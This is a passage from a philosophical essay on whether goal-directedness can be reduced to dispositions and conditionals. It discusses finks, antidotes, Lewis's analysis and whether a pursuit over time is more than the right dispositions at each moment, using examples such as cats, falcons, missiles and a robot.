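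- The cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if, if a mouse were to come out of the hole, the cat would catch it, by persistent means where necessary.
- The dog's pawing is directed at leaving the cave if and only if, if the door were to open in one way or another, the dog would go out.

"By persistent means" covers adjustments along the way, such as chasing the mouse if it runs. Neither conditional mentions intentions or purposes, so the repair is at least a candidate for a reduction. The repair also doesn't require past success. The dog can be trying to get out even if it is the first dog ever to paw at a door, and an experimenter could test the claim by opening the door. Even Vulcan is less of a problem, because the astronomers would quite plausibly have found the planet if it had existed.

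Impossible goals remain a problem. On the usual method of judging conditionals, "if it had been possible to square the circle, Hobbes would have squared it" is true, but only because the "if" part holds in no situation. The same conditional is therefore true of Hobbes's barber, who may never have thought about circles. Tugby concedes that impossible goals may also be a problem for the non-reductive theory he prefers.

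The repair doesn't work for the overshooting machine either. With *g* at 2.1, it will miss the light from any starting point except the light itself, with or without obstacles in the room. If we treated the bad setting as an obstacle and asked what would have happened with a better one, we would be changing the system as well as its surroundings, and with enough such changes a clock would also hit the light. A more promising idea is to mention only the response, not success, in the "then" part of the conditional. Whichever side the light is on, the machine would turn toward it. This is true of both machines, but it fails as a general definition because animals often approach things indirectly, as when a falcon climbs away from a pigeon before it dives.

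### What the cat is after now

Woodfield's repair does not rule out cream as the cat's goal. If someone put a bowl of it on the floor, the cat would go over and drink it, so by the same test its crouching is directed at drinking cream. The test does not distinguish a goal the cat is now pursuing from an interest it would pursue if it had the chance. People have countless such interests. A man running for a train might well stop to pick up a £50 note, but he is not running in order to find one.

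The obvious response is to ask what the behaviour contributes, but this doesn't always identify the goal. If the cat had been lying on the rug, it would have missed the mouse but could still have had the cream, so crouching at the hole helps only with the mouse. This test is close to Sommerhoff's requirement that mismatched responses should not lead to the outcome. But suppose the cat lies at the mousehole only because a hot pipe runs under the floor there. It isn't waiting for a mouse, yet its position would help it just as much if one appeared, and it would surely pounce.

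It seems to matter, then, whether the cat is there *because* being there is a way to get a mouse. In *Cognitive ethology*, Jonathan Bennett draws on a 1964 book by Charles Taylor to suggest a way to express this without presupposing goals. Roughly, an animal has *G* as its goal if it reliably does whatever would soon bring about *G*, provided it physically can. If its goal is to eat, it will kill when killing would let it eat, and climb when climbing would. The hunting cat would move to another hole if the mice started using that one, while the cat on the hot pipe would stay put.

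This separates the two cats, but it doesn't fit the original example very well. The mousehole is empty, so crouching there won't get the cat a mouse. The cat does what would work if there were a mouse inside, presumably because it takes there to be one. Someone who wants to reduce goals to behaviour then has to explain what it is for a cat to take there to be a mouse inside, without mentioning what the cat is trying to do.

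### Preventing the by-product

Kodaj uses Scheffler's phrase "the difficulty of multiple goals" for a separate problem, that of by-products. His reply there was to prevent the by-product and see whether the rat still went for the food. In the case of Scheffler's cat, the cream is an alternative to the mouse, not a by-product of catching it, so the reply does not apply directly. But a similar experiment would help. If the cat sees us lock the cream away, it will probably stay at the hole, but if it sees us brick up the hole, it will probably leave. We can treat the cat's current goal as the outcome whose removal would end its wait.

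The experiment works only if the cat notices the change. If the bricks are deep inside the wall, the cat may keep waiting. Some pursuits also continue after they have become hopeless, as Hobbes's did. So the test gives good evidence about many animals' goals, but it does not define those goals.

Kodaj considers effects that we cannot prevent. The rat's heart must keep beating while it eats, and the food must exert a tiny gravitational pull on it, but neither is a goal of the rat's. He answers that these conditions hold in any situation in which the rat is alive, so we should ignore them when we ask what it tends to do. Otherwise the same problem would arise for a wine glass, whose fragments attract one another very slightly by gravity when it breaks. We don't conclude that the glass is disposed to produce this attraction as well as to break. Kodaj admits that the exact solution is far from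 obvious, but he thinks the problem is no special objection to his theory of goals because it affects dispositions in general.

That is fair for heartbeats and gravity, but some inseparable effects occur only when the rat succeeds. Once the rat has eaten a piece of food, no rival can have it, and an experimenter can't let the rat eat it and still leave it for the rival. What the experimenter can do is offer the effect without the outcome, for example by providing a drain that the rat could push the food into. A rat that wanted only to deprive its rival might use the drain, while a rat that wanted to eat would not. (Kodaj could instead treat the effect as part of the goal, as he does when the rat touches the food with its snout, but then his theory would no longer distinguish these two rats.)

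In a few pairs of outcomes, neither can occur without the other. Suppose a child sets out to draw a closed shape with three straight sides and never thinks about its angles. A closed shape with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles. Whenever she would draw three sides, she would also draw three angles, and vice versa, so no conditional about what she would draw can show that her goal was the sides rather than the angles. If the two goals differ at all, they differ in how she thinks of the outcome.

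### A goal inside the system

Adams and Faber, who required negative feedback, also proposed that a goal-directed system contains an inner representation of its goal. As Tugby explains Adams's view, the feedback comes from this representation and not from the target. In a thermostat, the position of the dial might represent the target temperature. When it is 3°C outside, our heater runs at full power and the room still reaches only 18°C, but the dial remains at 20°C. On this view, the goal is 20°C because that is what the system represents.

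If this works, it solves most of the problems above at once. The cat represents a mouse rather than a bowl of cream. The astronomers could represent Vulcan, though there was no Vulcan to send them signals. Hobbes could think about squaring the circle, although nobody can do it, and the child could think about sides rather than angles.

The most common objection is that a thermostat does not literally represent anything. Its owner can read the dial, but that makes the dial a representation only for the owner. System-property theorists regard a thermostat's goal as intrinsic to it, so the representation that fixes the goal must be intrinsic too. Woodfield thought that talk of representation in such cases was at best a metaphor or analogy taken from minds. Tugby is sympathetic, though he allows that organisms, and perhaps sufficiently complex computers, can literally have inner representations.

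A badly calibrated thermostat shows why the dial is a doubtful case. Suppose the dial is at 20 but the device always keeps the room at 18°C. If the dial position represents whatever temperature the device tends to produce, it represents 18°C and the device is succeeding. Bad calibration could then never make a thermostat fail, and we would be back to reading the goal off what the system does. If the position represents 20°C because of the number printed beside it, the goal comes from the people who printed the number.

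The other objection is that representation may itself depend on goals. To represent something that does not exist, a state must have intentionality, that is, be *about* something. Tugby doubts that we can explain intentionality without appealing to ends or purposes, and Ehring made a similar charge of circularity in 1984. Garson gives a reason for the worry in *Function and Teleology*. Many philosophers explain misrepresentation as a kind of malfunction, like a kidney's. On their account, a sign misrepresents, roughly, when it fails to perform its function. Garson is discussing attempts to define functions by representations, but the point also applies to goals if, as Nagel thought, a part has a function because it contributes to a goal of the whole system. Goals would then depend on representations, representations on functions, and functions on goals.

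Adams and Faber could break the circle by explaining functions through natural selection. The state in the cat's brain would represent a mouse because similar states helped the cat's ancestors to catch mice. But then the accidental duplicate of a falcon, which has no ancestors, would represent nothing and so would have no goals, however well it hunted. Adams and Faber would have to give up the claim that a system has its goals because of its present organisation. Tugby therefore thinks conditionals probably offer the best hope of a reduction. But the conditional about the mouse may be false even when the cat is after one, for instance because its owner would offer it salmon as soon as the mouse appeared.

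## What do outside interferences do to the conditionals?

Suppose the cat at the mousehole is after a mouse, but its owner is standing behind it with a piece of salmon, which she will hold out as soon as a mouse appears. The conditional about the mouse is then false, because the cat would lose interest in the mouse and eat the salmon, which it much prefers. But no mouse has appeared yet, the owner has not moved, and the cat is still after a mouse. Tugby, who devised the case, compares it with a problem for conditional accounts of much simpler properties, such as fragility.

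### The wire and the electro-fink

On the simple analysis of dispositions, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if exposed to it. On this analysis, a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into any conductor that touched it.

In 1994, the philosopher C. B. Martin published a counterexample in which a machine, the electro-fink, switches off the power to a wire the instant a conductor touches it. Suppose nobody touches the wire all day. It is live the whole time, yet no current would have flowed if someone had touched it. Philosophers now use "fink" for anything that removes a disposition at the moment it would otherwise show itself.

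In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis discusses an objection about timing. If the machine takes even a moment to act, some current flows first, and the conditional is true. If it acts instantly, the example involves a very strange kind of causation, and we may not trust our judgements about it. Lewis answers that many responses take time. If we are asking whether the wire would electrocute someone, an ordinary fast circuit breaker can serve as the fink, because it can cut the power before the electrocution is complete. The objection has even less force against the cat example, since catching a mouse takes long enough for the owner to produce the salmon.

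Someone might also deny that the wire is live, since nobody could get a shock from it. Lewis replies with a story about a sorcerer who takes a liking to one glass from a production line. He leaves the glass alone unless someone strikes it, in which case he will instantly cast a spell that stops it from breaking. The glass is exactly like the others, and they are fragile, so Lewis concludes that it is fragile too. He assumes that a thing's dispositions depend only on what it is like in itself and on the laws of nature.

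We can say the same about the cat. Suppose an exact duplicate is crouching at a similar hole next door, where the owner is out. It would be odd if only the duplicate were hunting, just because of what someone in the first cat's house is holding. System-property theorists in particular can't easily say that only the duplicate is hunting, because they think a system has its goals in virtue of its own present organisation.

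### Goals that would not survive the test

Tugby's other example, in *Teleology*, builds on Scheffler's dog, which paws at the door of a cave in order to get out. Suppose there is a deep freeze outside. If someone opened the door, the dog would feel the cold on its nose and decide to stay in. If we inferred its goal from this conditional, we would conclude that it had been pawing at the door in order to stay in the cave.

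Nissen used similar cases against Nagel in 1981, well before Martin's article. One person wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. Another wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle almost immediately. Each has the goal, but neither would show the persistence Nagel's theory requires.

The would-be lock-opener is a less convincing case than the cat, because his timidity is part of him. Discussing the related problem of what it is to follow a rule, Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that we can't treat a person's contrary tendencies as mere interference if those tendencies are fairly permanent and belong to the person. By this standard, a man who would give up at the sight of any difficult lock perhaps only half wants to open the door. The weight-lifter, however, would probably still want to lift the weight after pulling the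 muscle, so he would lose the ability but not the goal.

### Lewis's repair

A finked glass would not break because it would lose the causal base of its fragility. Lewis therefore asks what would happen if the glass kept this base for as long as breaking takes. On his analysis, *x* is disposed at time *t* to respond in way *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has some intrinsic property *B* at *t*, and there is some later time *t′*, such that:

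- if *x* underwent *s* at *t* and kept *B* until *t′*, then *s* and *x*'s having *B* would together cause *x* to respond in way *r*.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings are like. Lewis also requires *B* to include everything about *x* itself that would help cause the response. Otherwise, a glass with only half the properties it needs to be fragile would count as fragile if striking it would give it the other half.

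Tugby adapts the analysis to the cat. The cat's crouching at *t* is directed at catching a mouse if and only if:

- if a mouse came out at *t*, and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties until *t′*, the cat would catch the mouse, by persistent means where necessary.

This works because the longer "if" part picks out different situations. The cat would not catch a mouse if one appeared, but it would if a mouse appeared and the cat stayed interested in it. The second situation is less likely, since the owner is holding the salmon, but the claim about it can still be true.

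The repair also deals with the other cases. The dog would leave the cave if it kept its desire to be outside. The man at the door would unlock it if he kept his nerve, and the weight-lifter would succeed if his muscle stayed sound.

We can't require that the cat stay exactly as it is, for a reason Lewis gives in the case of the glass. A glass that stayed exactly the same when struck would not bend or vibrate, so it would not break. Similarly, a cat that stayed exactly the same when a mouse appeared would never leave its crouch. It has to keep some of its properties and change others. If we defined the ones it must keep as those that make up its pursuit of the mouse, the analysis would be circular. Lewis avoids this by requiring only that there be *some* property that would do the causing, without saying which.

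He also allows this property to include the absence of something, such as fear. This helps with a variation in which the cat still wants the mouse but wants the salmon more, because the property the cat would have to keep is wanting the mouse and not wanting anything else more.

But Lewis's clause works less well for goals than for dispositions. The weight-lifter has a sound muscle now, so we can ask what would happen if it stayed sound. A man who is too weak to lift the weight has no property that, if he kept it, would get the weight off the floor. The analysis therefore implies that only the weight-lifter is trying to lift the weight, though both men grip the bar and strain in the same way. Lewis was analysing dispositions, and the weak man is not disposed to lift the weight, so the mistake arises only when we use the analysis to define goals.

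### Interference that leaves the system alone

Alexander Bird replied to Lewis in 1998 with a different kind of counterexample. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a runaway chain reaction. Engineers can prevent this by inserting boron rods, which absorb the neutrons that would keep the reaction going. The rods don't change the uranium itself, so it keeps the causal base of its disposition the whole time, but no runaway reaction occurs. Bird called such a factor an antidote, and others call it a mask. Lewis's clause can't exclude antidotes, because they leave in place the property that the clause holds fixed.

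Tugby gives a similar case for goals, adapted from an example that Ehring used against Nagel in 1984. A bird of prey regularly misses its target and only wounds it. Tugby suggests that the prey might cast unusual shadows that disorient the bird. The bird would still be trying to kill, but it would not succeed.

Lewis could reply that the shadows affect the bird's brain, so the bird may not have kept all the properties it needs. For a cleaner example, suppose the cat's owner has no salmon but has rigged a pane of glass to drop in front of the mousehole when a mouse comes out. The cat would pounce and hit the glass. It would catch nothing, even though it kept every property that usually enables it to catch mice, including its hunger, attention and muscles.

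Lewis had already considered antidotes in the ordinary sense. We might define a poison as a substance disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but it would be more accurate to say "anyone who swallows it *without an antidote*". This approach corrects the stimulus and leaves the analysis of dispositions unchanged. Lewis thought the choice between correcting the stimulus and changing the analysis might be only a matter of book-keeping. *Improving Bird's Antidotes* (2003) agrees that this approach can save the conditional analysis from Bird's cases, but argues that the cases succeed if we assume that dispositions are intrinsic. This is a problem for system-property theorists, who assume that goals are intrinsic.

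The conditional is easy to correct when we know the interference. We can say that the cat is disposed to catch a mouse when a mouse appears and no glass comes down. But a definition of goals also has to exclude interferences that nobody has thought of, so the theorist needs a general way to do this.

### What is an obstacle?

Woodfield's repair was meant to do this by asking how the behaviour would have ended without any obstacles. If the salmon and the glass both count as obstacles, the repair correctly implies that the cat's goal is to catch a mouse. But this result depends on what "obstacle" means, and Tugby argues that the theorist has no good way to define it.

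We cannot deal with obstacles just by listing them. The list for the cat would include salmon, panes of glass, barking dogs, earthquakes and sudden cramps, and we could always add more. Even a complete list for the cat would not tell us what having a goal is in general, because the list for a missile would be different. Listing kinds of objects would not be enough either, because the same object can help or hinder. A wall may keep the cat from the mouse or trap the mouse in a corner.

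If we instead define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome, the conditional means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it, which is true of any outcome. Suppose the outcome is that the crouching cat recites the alphabet. The cat lacks a suitable throat and has never learned the letters, and both count as obstacles because Woodfield included missing essentials. If all the obstacles were removed, the cat would recite the alphabet, so by this test reciting it is also a goal of the cat's crouching.

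A more modest proposal defines an obstacle as anything outside the system that changes the course it would otherwise have taken. This definition isn't trivial, but it gives the wrong results. When a falcon chases a pigeon, the pigeon changes the falcon's course more than anything else does, so the definition counts the falcon's target as an obstacle.

The theorist could also mention the goal in the conditional, and say that if the door were open *and the dog's goal were unchanged*, the dog would go out. This excludes the effect of the cold, but it makes the definition circular. Mentioning the dog's intention or purpose instead would also make it circular.

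Martin had raised a similar difficulty about fragility. Saying that a fragile glass would break if struck, other things being equal, makes the analysis circular if the things that must be equal include the glass's dispositions, which is the natural answer. Lewis avoided this by holding fixed a property that we can describe without mentioning dispositions, which he could do because a fink changes the glass. An antidote need not change the object, so we have to describe what is absent from its surroundings. It is hard to say what these absences have in common except that they leave the system free to reach its goal.

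Appealing to *ideal* conditions raises the same problem. Suppose we say that the dog would go out if the door opened in ideal conditions. As Tugby points out, we need some idea of the dog's goal before we can decide which conditions are ideal, and so before we can rule out a deep freeze. A kitchen with many mice and no cream is ideal if our cat is after mice and hopeless if it is after cream.

Requiring *normal* conditions would let us find out by observation whether the conditions are met, but *Teleological Dispositions* (Kroll 2017) cites Michael Fara's reply that interference is itself quite normal. Tired people are disposed to fall asleep, but street noise often keeps them awake. On a noisy enough street, it's normal for them to lie awake, though they are still disposed to sleep. If we say that such nights aren't normal *for someone disposed to sleep*, then "normal conditions" just means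 conditions in which the disposition has its effect, and the analysis is trivial again.

Kroll also considers a proposal based on processes. When a poison starts to damage the body, a process has begun, and the poison would kill if nothing outside that process interfered. The cat's pounce is also a process, and the glass is outside it. Kroll thinks this cannot be a full definition, because it would count a sturdy block as disposed to shatter if the block would shatter through a freak coincidence. He does think that once a disposition has started to act, the thing would respond if the process continued without interruption. But he argues that we are entitled to speak of interruption only if the process is directed at an end.

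He seems to be right about goals. A falcon chasing a pigeon stops if it flies into a net, and it also stops if it catches the pigeon. We call only the first an interruption, because we already know what the chase was for. A reductionist would have to draw this distinction without relying on that knowledge.

### Success in a suitable proportion of cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008) try to avoid the problem by not excluding interference. On their account, a thing is disposed to respond to a condition if and only if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which the condition holds. Cases with finks and antidotes count as failures, but the thing still has the disposition if it succeeds in enough of the cases, so nobody has to define an obstacle. Applied to goals, the proposal would be that the cat is after a mouse if it would catch one in a suitable proportion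 of the possible cases in which a mouse appears.

Suppose our cat catches 90% of mice when there is no salmon and none when there is. If salmon appears in a proportion *s* of the cases, the cat's overall rate of success is

0.9 × (1 − *s*)

The cat succeeds in 81% of cases if salmon appears in 10% of them, but in only 36% if salmon appears in 60%. If a suitable proportion is one half, the cat counts as being after a mouse only when salmon appears in less than about 44% of cases. But the cat's hunger, skill and way of watching the hole don't depend on how often salmon appears.

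Manley and Wasserman would answer that their proportion covers all possible cases, including ones far from this kitchen, so the owner's shopping makes no difference. That is fair, but we then need a value of *s* for all possible cases in which a mouse appears, and it isn't clear what could determine it. There are infinitely many possible cases with salmon and infinitely many without, so we can't find the proportion by counting. We could give some cases more weight than others, but Kroll, following Troy Cross, replies that this is hardly better than appealing to normal conditions. If we gave no weight to the cases with salmon, we would get the 90% we wanted, but only by treating salmon as an obstacle.

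Kroll also describes a disposition that almost never has its effect. His computer's processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding processes, which is why the computer has fans and a heatsink. Anyone able to build such a processor would know that it needed cooling, so in nearly all the possible cases in which one is working hard, something keeps it cool, even though it is still disposed to overheat.

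Something similar is true of small children. A toddler who heads for the top of the stairs may be trying very hard to go down them. But toddlers need adults to survive, and the adults usually pick them up in time. This doesn't mean that toddlers seldom try to go down the stairs. We could lower the proportion that counts as suitable, but a very low one would cover many outcomes that the toddler isn't pursuing.

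Tugby also mentions a worry Barbara Vetter raised in 2011, that the conditionals become trivial. Roughly, it concerns how fully we describe each case. If a case is only "a mouse appears in a kitchen", someone might be standing there with salmon, so the old counterexamples still apply. To exclude them, we have to describe the case completely, but a complete description already includes whether the cat catches the mouse. The conditional "if all of this happened, the cat would catch the mouse" is then trivially true or trivially false. A reductionist might accept this and define goals by the proportion of possibilities in which the system succeeds. That could still be a reduction, but it would no longer use conditionals to explain goals.

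### Have later defenders found an answer?

Some philosophers have tried to save even the simple analysis. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, distinguishes the everyday claim that a wire is live from the more exact claim that it is disposed at noon to conduct current when touched by a conductor. He argues that finks do not refute the simple conditional as an analysis of the exact claim. He may be right about wires, but this helps little with goals, because "the cat is after a mouse" is an everyday claim, like "the wire is live", and it remains true while the owner waits with her salmon. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that two other attempts, by Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, fail for similar reasons.

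Philosophers disagree more about Lewis's version. Busck Gundersen (2017) examined a range of strategies for defending it against antidotes and concluded that none works, because some fail outright and the others threaten to make Lewis's own additions redundant. We might expect this redundancy, since a clause that excluded every kind of interference would exclude finks too, and there would be no need to hold the causal base fixed. But *Lewis' Conditional Analysis of Dispositions Revisited and Revised* (2018) argued that a reformulated version can avoid the problem of antidotes.

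So reductionists have a good answer to finks, but no generally accepted answer to antidotes. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved an answer impossible, but he thinks the record is a reason to look for another approach. Even a successful analysis of dispositions would not be enough for a theory of goals. The theory would still have to cover the man who is too weak to lift the weight, and explain why the cat's crouching is not aimed at getting cream, even though the cat would happily drink some.

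A reductionist could also stop looking for the right conditional. Lewis mentions the philosopher D. M. Armstrong's view that a disposition is identical to its causal base. On the corresponding view, the cat's being after a mouse is a state of its brain and body. The salmon and the glass would then be irrelevant, because the cat is in this state whatever its owner is about to do. But a missile chasing an aircraft has no brain, so its goal would have to be a different kind of state, and the view would not explain what the two states have in common. The obvious answer is that both would bring about a certain outcome if nothing got in the way, which brings back the problem of saying what counts as getting in the way.

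## Is pursuing a goal over time more than having the right dispositions at each moment?

A cat that settles down at a mousehole at noon may still be there at three. It is already hard to say what makes it true that the cat is after a mouse at any one moment, but a theory of goals must also explain what makes it true that the cat pursued a mouse all afternoon. The simplest proposal is that the cat pursued a mouse from noon to three if it was after one at every moment in between. Many facts about stretches of time work like this. For example, bathwater stays warm for an hour if and only if it is warm at every moment of the hour. But telling a story is different. Someone who drew words from a hat and read them aloud might by a fluke produce a well-known story, but they would not have been telling it.

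### The atomistic analysis

The proposal is *atomistic*, because it builds a pursuit out of its smallest parts. Let *S* be a system and *G* an outcome, and suppose we have settled which starting points and obstacles matter. Then:

- *S* pursues *G* from *t*₁ to *t*₂ if and only if, at every moment *t* from *t*₁ to *t*₂, the plasticity conditionals for *G* are true of *S*.

For a falcon at 12:03, one such conditional is that if the pigeon had turned left then, the falcon would still have caught it. We can deal with finks by adding Lewis's clause, which makes the conditional about what would happen if the falcon kept the causal base of its disposition for long enough. Antidotes are still a problem, but they arise at each moment and have little to do with how the moments combine.

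The analysis suits anyone who agrees with the system-property theorists that goal-directedness is a property a system has at a given moment. It also seems to avoid the usual complaints about teleology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists four that Ernst Mayr identified in 1988: talk of purposes seems to invoke a special life force, imply causation from the future, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute minds to things that have none. A fifth, for which the entry cites Allen and Bekoff (1995), is that nobody can test such talk.

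Kodaj reports an argument by John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan (2006) against causation from the future. If goals worked that way, a foetus that died in an accident at three months could not have been developing toward birth, since its birth never happened and could not cause anything. Appealing to a birth in some nearby possible situation may not help, because Kodaj doubts that merely possible events can cause anything. The atomistic analysis needs neither kind of cause. It requires only that the foetus would have reached birth under various conditions, and its organisation at three months can make that true.

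The analysis doesn't require a history either. We can find out whether the falcon is hunting at 12:03 without knowing what it was doing at 12:02. An experimenter can't test whether a falcon has the right dispositions at every moment by disturbing it throughout a single chase, but with enough similar falcons, she could disturb each at a different moment and make the intervals between those moments as short as she liked.

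### The falling rock and the Moon Stone

Hawthorne and Nolan's own criterion for goal-directed movement also works moment by moment. Their example is a rock that seeks the centre of the Earth, as rocks do in Aristotle's physics. As Kodaj quotes the criterion, at any time *t* the rock continues its path so that, for some period after *t*, it moves toward its end faster than it would on any other path open to it. Hawthorne and Nolan compare only what the rock could do next because such a rock doesn't always take the quickest path overall. If someone drops it down a well in which a bucket is hanging, the quickest path to the centre goes round the bucket, but the rock falls in. Just above the bucket, falling straight down brings the rock closer to the centre faster than moving sideways does.

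This criterion handles failure well. The rock in the bucket never reaches the centre of the Earth, but it was heading there at every moment of its fall. (Real rocks don't always meet the criterion. Kodaj points out that a stone released at the International Space Station would not.)

Kodaj's counterexample is an imaginary rock called the Moon Stone. Unless something holds it back, it jumps instantaneously toward the Moon every five seconds, covering 99.9% of the remaining distance, or all of it once the Moon is no more than a kilometre away. Between jumps it falls toward the Earth exactly as Hawthorne and Nolan's rock would. If it starts 380,000 km from the Moon, and we ignore the short falls between jumps, it is 380 km away after one jump and 380 metres away after two. The third jump puts it on the Moon, fifteen seconds after its release.

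If the stone has a goal, it is surely to reach the Moon. Yet by Hawthorne and Nolan's criterion, the stone is seeking the centre of the Earth the whole time. The criterion concerns only some period after each moment, however short. At 4.9 seconds, the tenth of a second left before the jump is enough. On a path without jumps, getting closer at every moment adds up to getting closer overall. Because the Moon Stone's path has a jump, the stone can get closer to the Earth at every moment and still end up on the Moon.

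One of Kodaj's reviewers objected that nothing could move like this. Kodaj replies that the case need only be conceivable, because he is testing a claim about what having a goal is, and such a claim would have to hold under any laws of nature. He also considers excluding jumps from the criterion, but then the Moon Stone would have no goal, which he thinks is wrong too. We can make a similar point with a case that breaks no laws of nature. If the current carries a swimmer back a little between strokes, he spends part of each second moving away from the shore he is trying to reach.

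None of this refutes the atomistic analysis, because plasticity conditionals concern where a system would end up, not which way it is moving. Wherever on Earth we released the Moon Stone, it would reach the Moon, and if we knocked it aside between jumps, it would jump from its new position. These conditionals are true throughout the fifteen seconds, while the corresponding ones about the centre of the Earth are false.

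### Delay, and a war that has not begun

Kodaj also objects to Hawthorne and Nolan that many goals are not places. Louis, who strives to conquer Prussia, may delay his attack to make his victory more decisive. A foetus also develops more slowly than its chemistry would allow. Pursuing a goal doesn't require doing as well as possible by other measures. Kodaj allows that a commander can be pursuing victory even if he loses more soldiers than the best commander would have.

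The atomistic analysis can deal with Louis's delay. While he sits in camp waiting for reinforcements, it may be true that he would still conquer Prussia if a bridge collapsed or the Prussians moved north. But conditionals about the eventual outcome can also become true too early. Suppose that in the autumn Louis has not yet thought about Prussia, but he is so vain and quarrelsome that he would be at war with it by spring whatever happened in between, and his army is strong enough to win. All the conditionals about conquering Prussia are then already true, though he is not yet trying to conquer it. Lewis's clause doesn't help, because Louis's vanity is a property he already has, and if he kept it, it would help cause the conquest.

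The atomist could require that Louis would start responding to a disturbance within a set time, say an hour. This excludes the king who hasn't thought about Prussia. It may also exclude the king in camp, who might not react to a collapsed bridge until his engineers report it the next morning.

### A controller redrawn every second

An invented case more directly challenges the idea that having the right dispositions at each moment is enough. A robot is in a room with a lamp at the far end, about a minute's travel away. Once a second, a random device erases the program that steers the robot and installs one of ten programs. One steers toward the lamp and around anything in the way, and the other nine steer toward other things, such as the door. By chance, the device picks the lamp program sixty times in a row. The odds against this are about 10⁶⁰ to 1, but it is possible. The robot crosses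 the room, goes around a bookcase and reaches the lamp.

To decide whether the robot pursued the lamp for the whole minute, we can ask whether it would still have reached the lamp if a chair had been in its way twenty seconds in. The answer may well be yes if we hold the later random draws fixed, on the ground that a chair wouldn't have affected them. If we don't hold them fixed, the answer is almost certainly no, because the robot would have needed at least forty more lucky draws. Philosophers disagree about whether to hold the results of chance processes fixed in such cases.

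Lewis's clause makes this disagreement irrelevant. If a chair had been in the way *and the robot had kept its present program until it arrived*, it would have gone round the chair and reached the lamp. The same is true at every other moment of the minute, so on the atomistic analysis the robot pursued the lamp from start to finish.

An atomist could accept this result and say that the robot was simply lucky to keep pursuing the same thing. That is partly right, since at each moment the robot had a program steering it toward the lamp, but the minute as a whole did not contain a single pursuit. After half a minute, the robot moves sideways to get round the bookcase. In an ordinary robot, this detour makes sense because the robot will still be heading for the lamp once it is past the bookcase. Our robot's detour doesn't make it any more likely to head for the lamp afterwards, and the next draw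 could just as easily send it to the door.

We can express the difference with another conditional. If an ordinary robot had been seeking the door at second 40, it would also have been seeking the door at second 41. The redrawn robot's aim at second 41 does not depend on its aim at second 40. Its position does carry over from one second to the next, which is why it gets across the room. The atomistic analysis treats each moment separately, so it leaves out the dependence of later aims on earlier ones.

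Dropping Lewis's clause would exclude the robot, but it would also wrongly imply that the cat whose owner is ready with salmon is not after a mouse.

### Gaps in a pursuit

The opposite problem arises when a goal seems to last while the conditionals are false. A woman driving from Paris to Rome spends the night at a hotel in Lyon. At three in the morning, it seems true that she is still on her way to Rome. But if thieves took her car then, she would do nothing about it, because she is asleep.

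The natural reply is that if she found the car gone at eight, she would take a train, so the conditional about reaching Rome is true after all. This works if we allow at least five hours for a response. But suppose a falcon is cleaning its feathers. In ten minutes it will hunt, and it will catch something from almost any starting point. If a five-hour delay is acceptable, the falcon is already pursuing its prey while it cleans its feathers. No single time limit gives the right answer for both, because the woman's delay is much longer than the falcon's.

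Sometimes even the long-range conditionals stop being true. Suppose divers looking for a wreck have run out of money and stopped for the winter. They plan to resume in spring if someone pays, but nobody will. If the wreck had been a mile further east, they still would not have found it. People could reasonably disagree about whether the divers are still searching in January or only still want to find the wreck.

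The atomist might use that distinction in both cases and say that the sleeping woman *has* the goal of reaching Rome but *pursues* it only while she is on the road. That is a sensible way to talk, but we still need to know what makes her driving before and after she sleeps part of one journey rather than two separate trips to Rome.

### What could join the moments?

One candidate is a lasting causal base. Lewis's clause requires that at each moment there be *some* property that would bring about the outcome, and it can be a different property each time. We could instead require a single property that the system has throughout:

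- atomistic: for every moment *t*, there is a base *B* that *S* has at *t*;
- joined: there is a base *B* that *S* has at every moment *t*.

This change of order is not quite enough for the robot, because the lamp program is the same program each time, so in one sense the robot has the same base throughout. We have to add that the robot has this base at later moments because it had it earlier, not because of a new draw. A reductionist can accept all of this, since it mentions only causes and properties.

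But a pursuit can outlast its causal base. If a missile's main controller fails in flight and a spare of a different design takes over, the missile's pursuit of its target continues on a new base. The base can also remain after a pursuit ends. A falcon may hunt on Monday and again on Tuesday with the same muscles, nerves and appetite, but these are two separate hunts.

Appealing to a lasting intention works better for people. The woman keeps her intention to reach Rome while she sleeps, and Louis keeps his plan while he waits. Before he has thought of Prussia he has no such plan, which is why his campaign has not begun. But system-property theorists cannot appeal to intentions, as Tugby notes, and they can appeal to a lasting inner representation only if they can explain representation without purposes. The account would also still need causal continuity. If each of the robot's programs contained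 a map with the lamp marked on it, the robot would have sixty maps in succession but no single map that lasted.

The remaining candidate is an ongoing process in which later stages continue what earlier stages began. Barandiaran and Rama's requirements for goal-directed behaviour have this form. The behaviour must begin in a way that distinguishes it as an action with a certain goal. While it lasts, it must compensate for disturbances or switch strategies. It must also end appropriately, for instance when the system registers success and moves on, or gives up in a way that fits its other activities. The robot fails the last requirement because each of its programs stops after a second, whether or not the robot has reached the lamp.

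This covers the missile with two controllers, if the second takes over with the target's last known position when the first fails. It also covers the journey to Rome, because the woman sets off in the morning from Lyon and not from Paris. But it is hard to say what counts as carrying forward. Barandiaran and Rama define a beginning and an end by their relation to a goal, which a reductionist can't do at the outset. Causal influence is too weak a condition, because one hunt can influence a later, separate one. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water and is carved deeper by the flow. In the same way, Monday's hunt may strengthen the habits behind Tuesday's.

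A reductionist could say that two stages belong to one pursuit of *G* if the later disposition to reach *G* exists because of the earlier one, the later stage starts from what the earlier one achieved, and *G* has not occurred in between. This criterion doesn't mention purpose, and it counts Monday's and Tuesday's successful hunts as two pursuits and the two days of driving as one. It is harder to apply after a failure. If a falcon loses sight of a pigeon, rests, and then goes after the same pigeon from its new perch, it might have paused one chase or given it up and started another. Perhaps there is often no definite answer, and a reductionist can accept that. The drawback is that pursuit over time no longer consists only of facts about the system at each moment. To know whether the robot is in the middle of a pursuit at 12:03, we need to know how it got its program, though we still don't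 need to know anything about its evolution or its designer.

### The life of a fern

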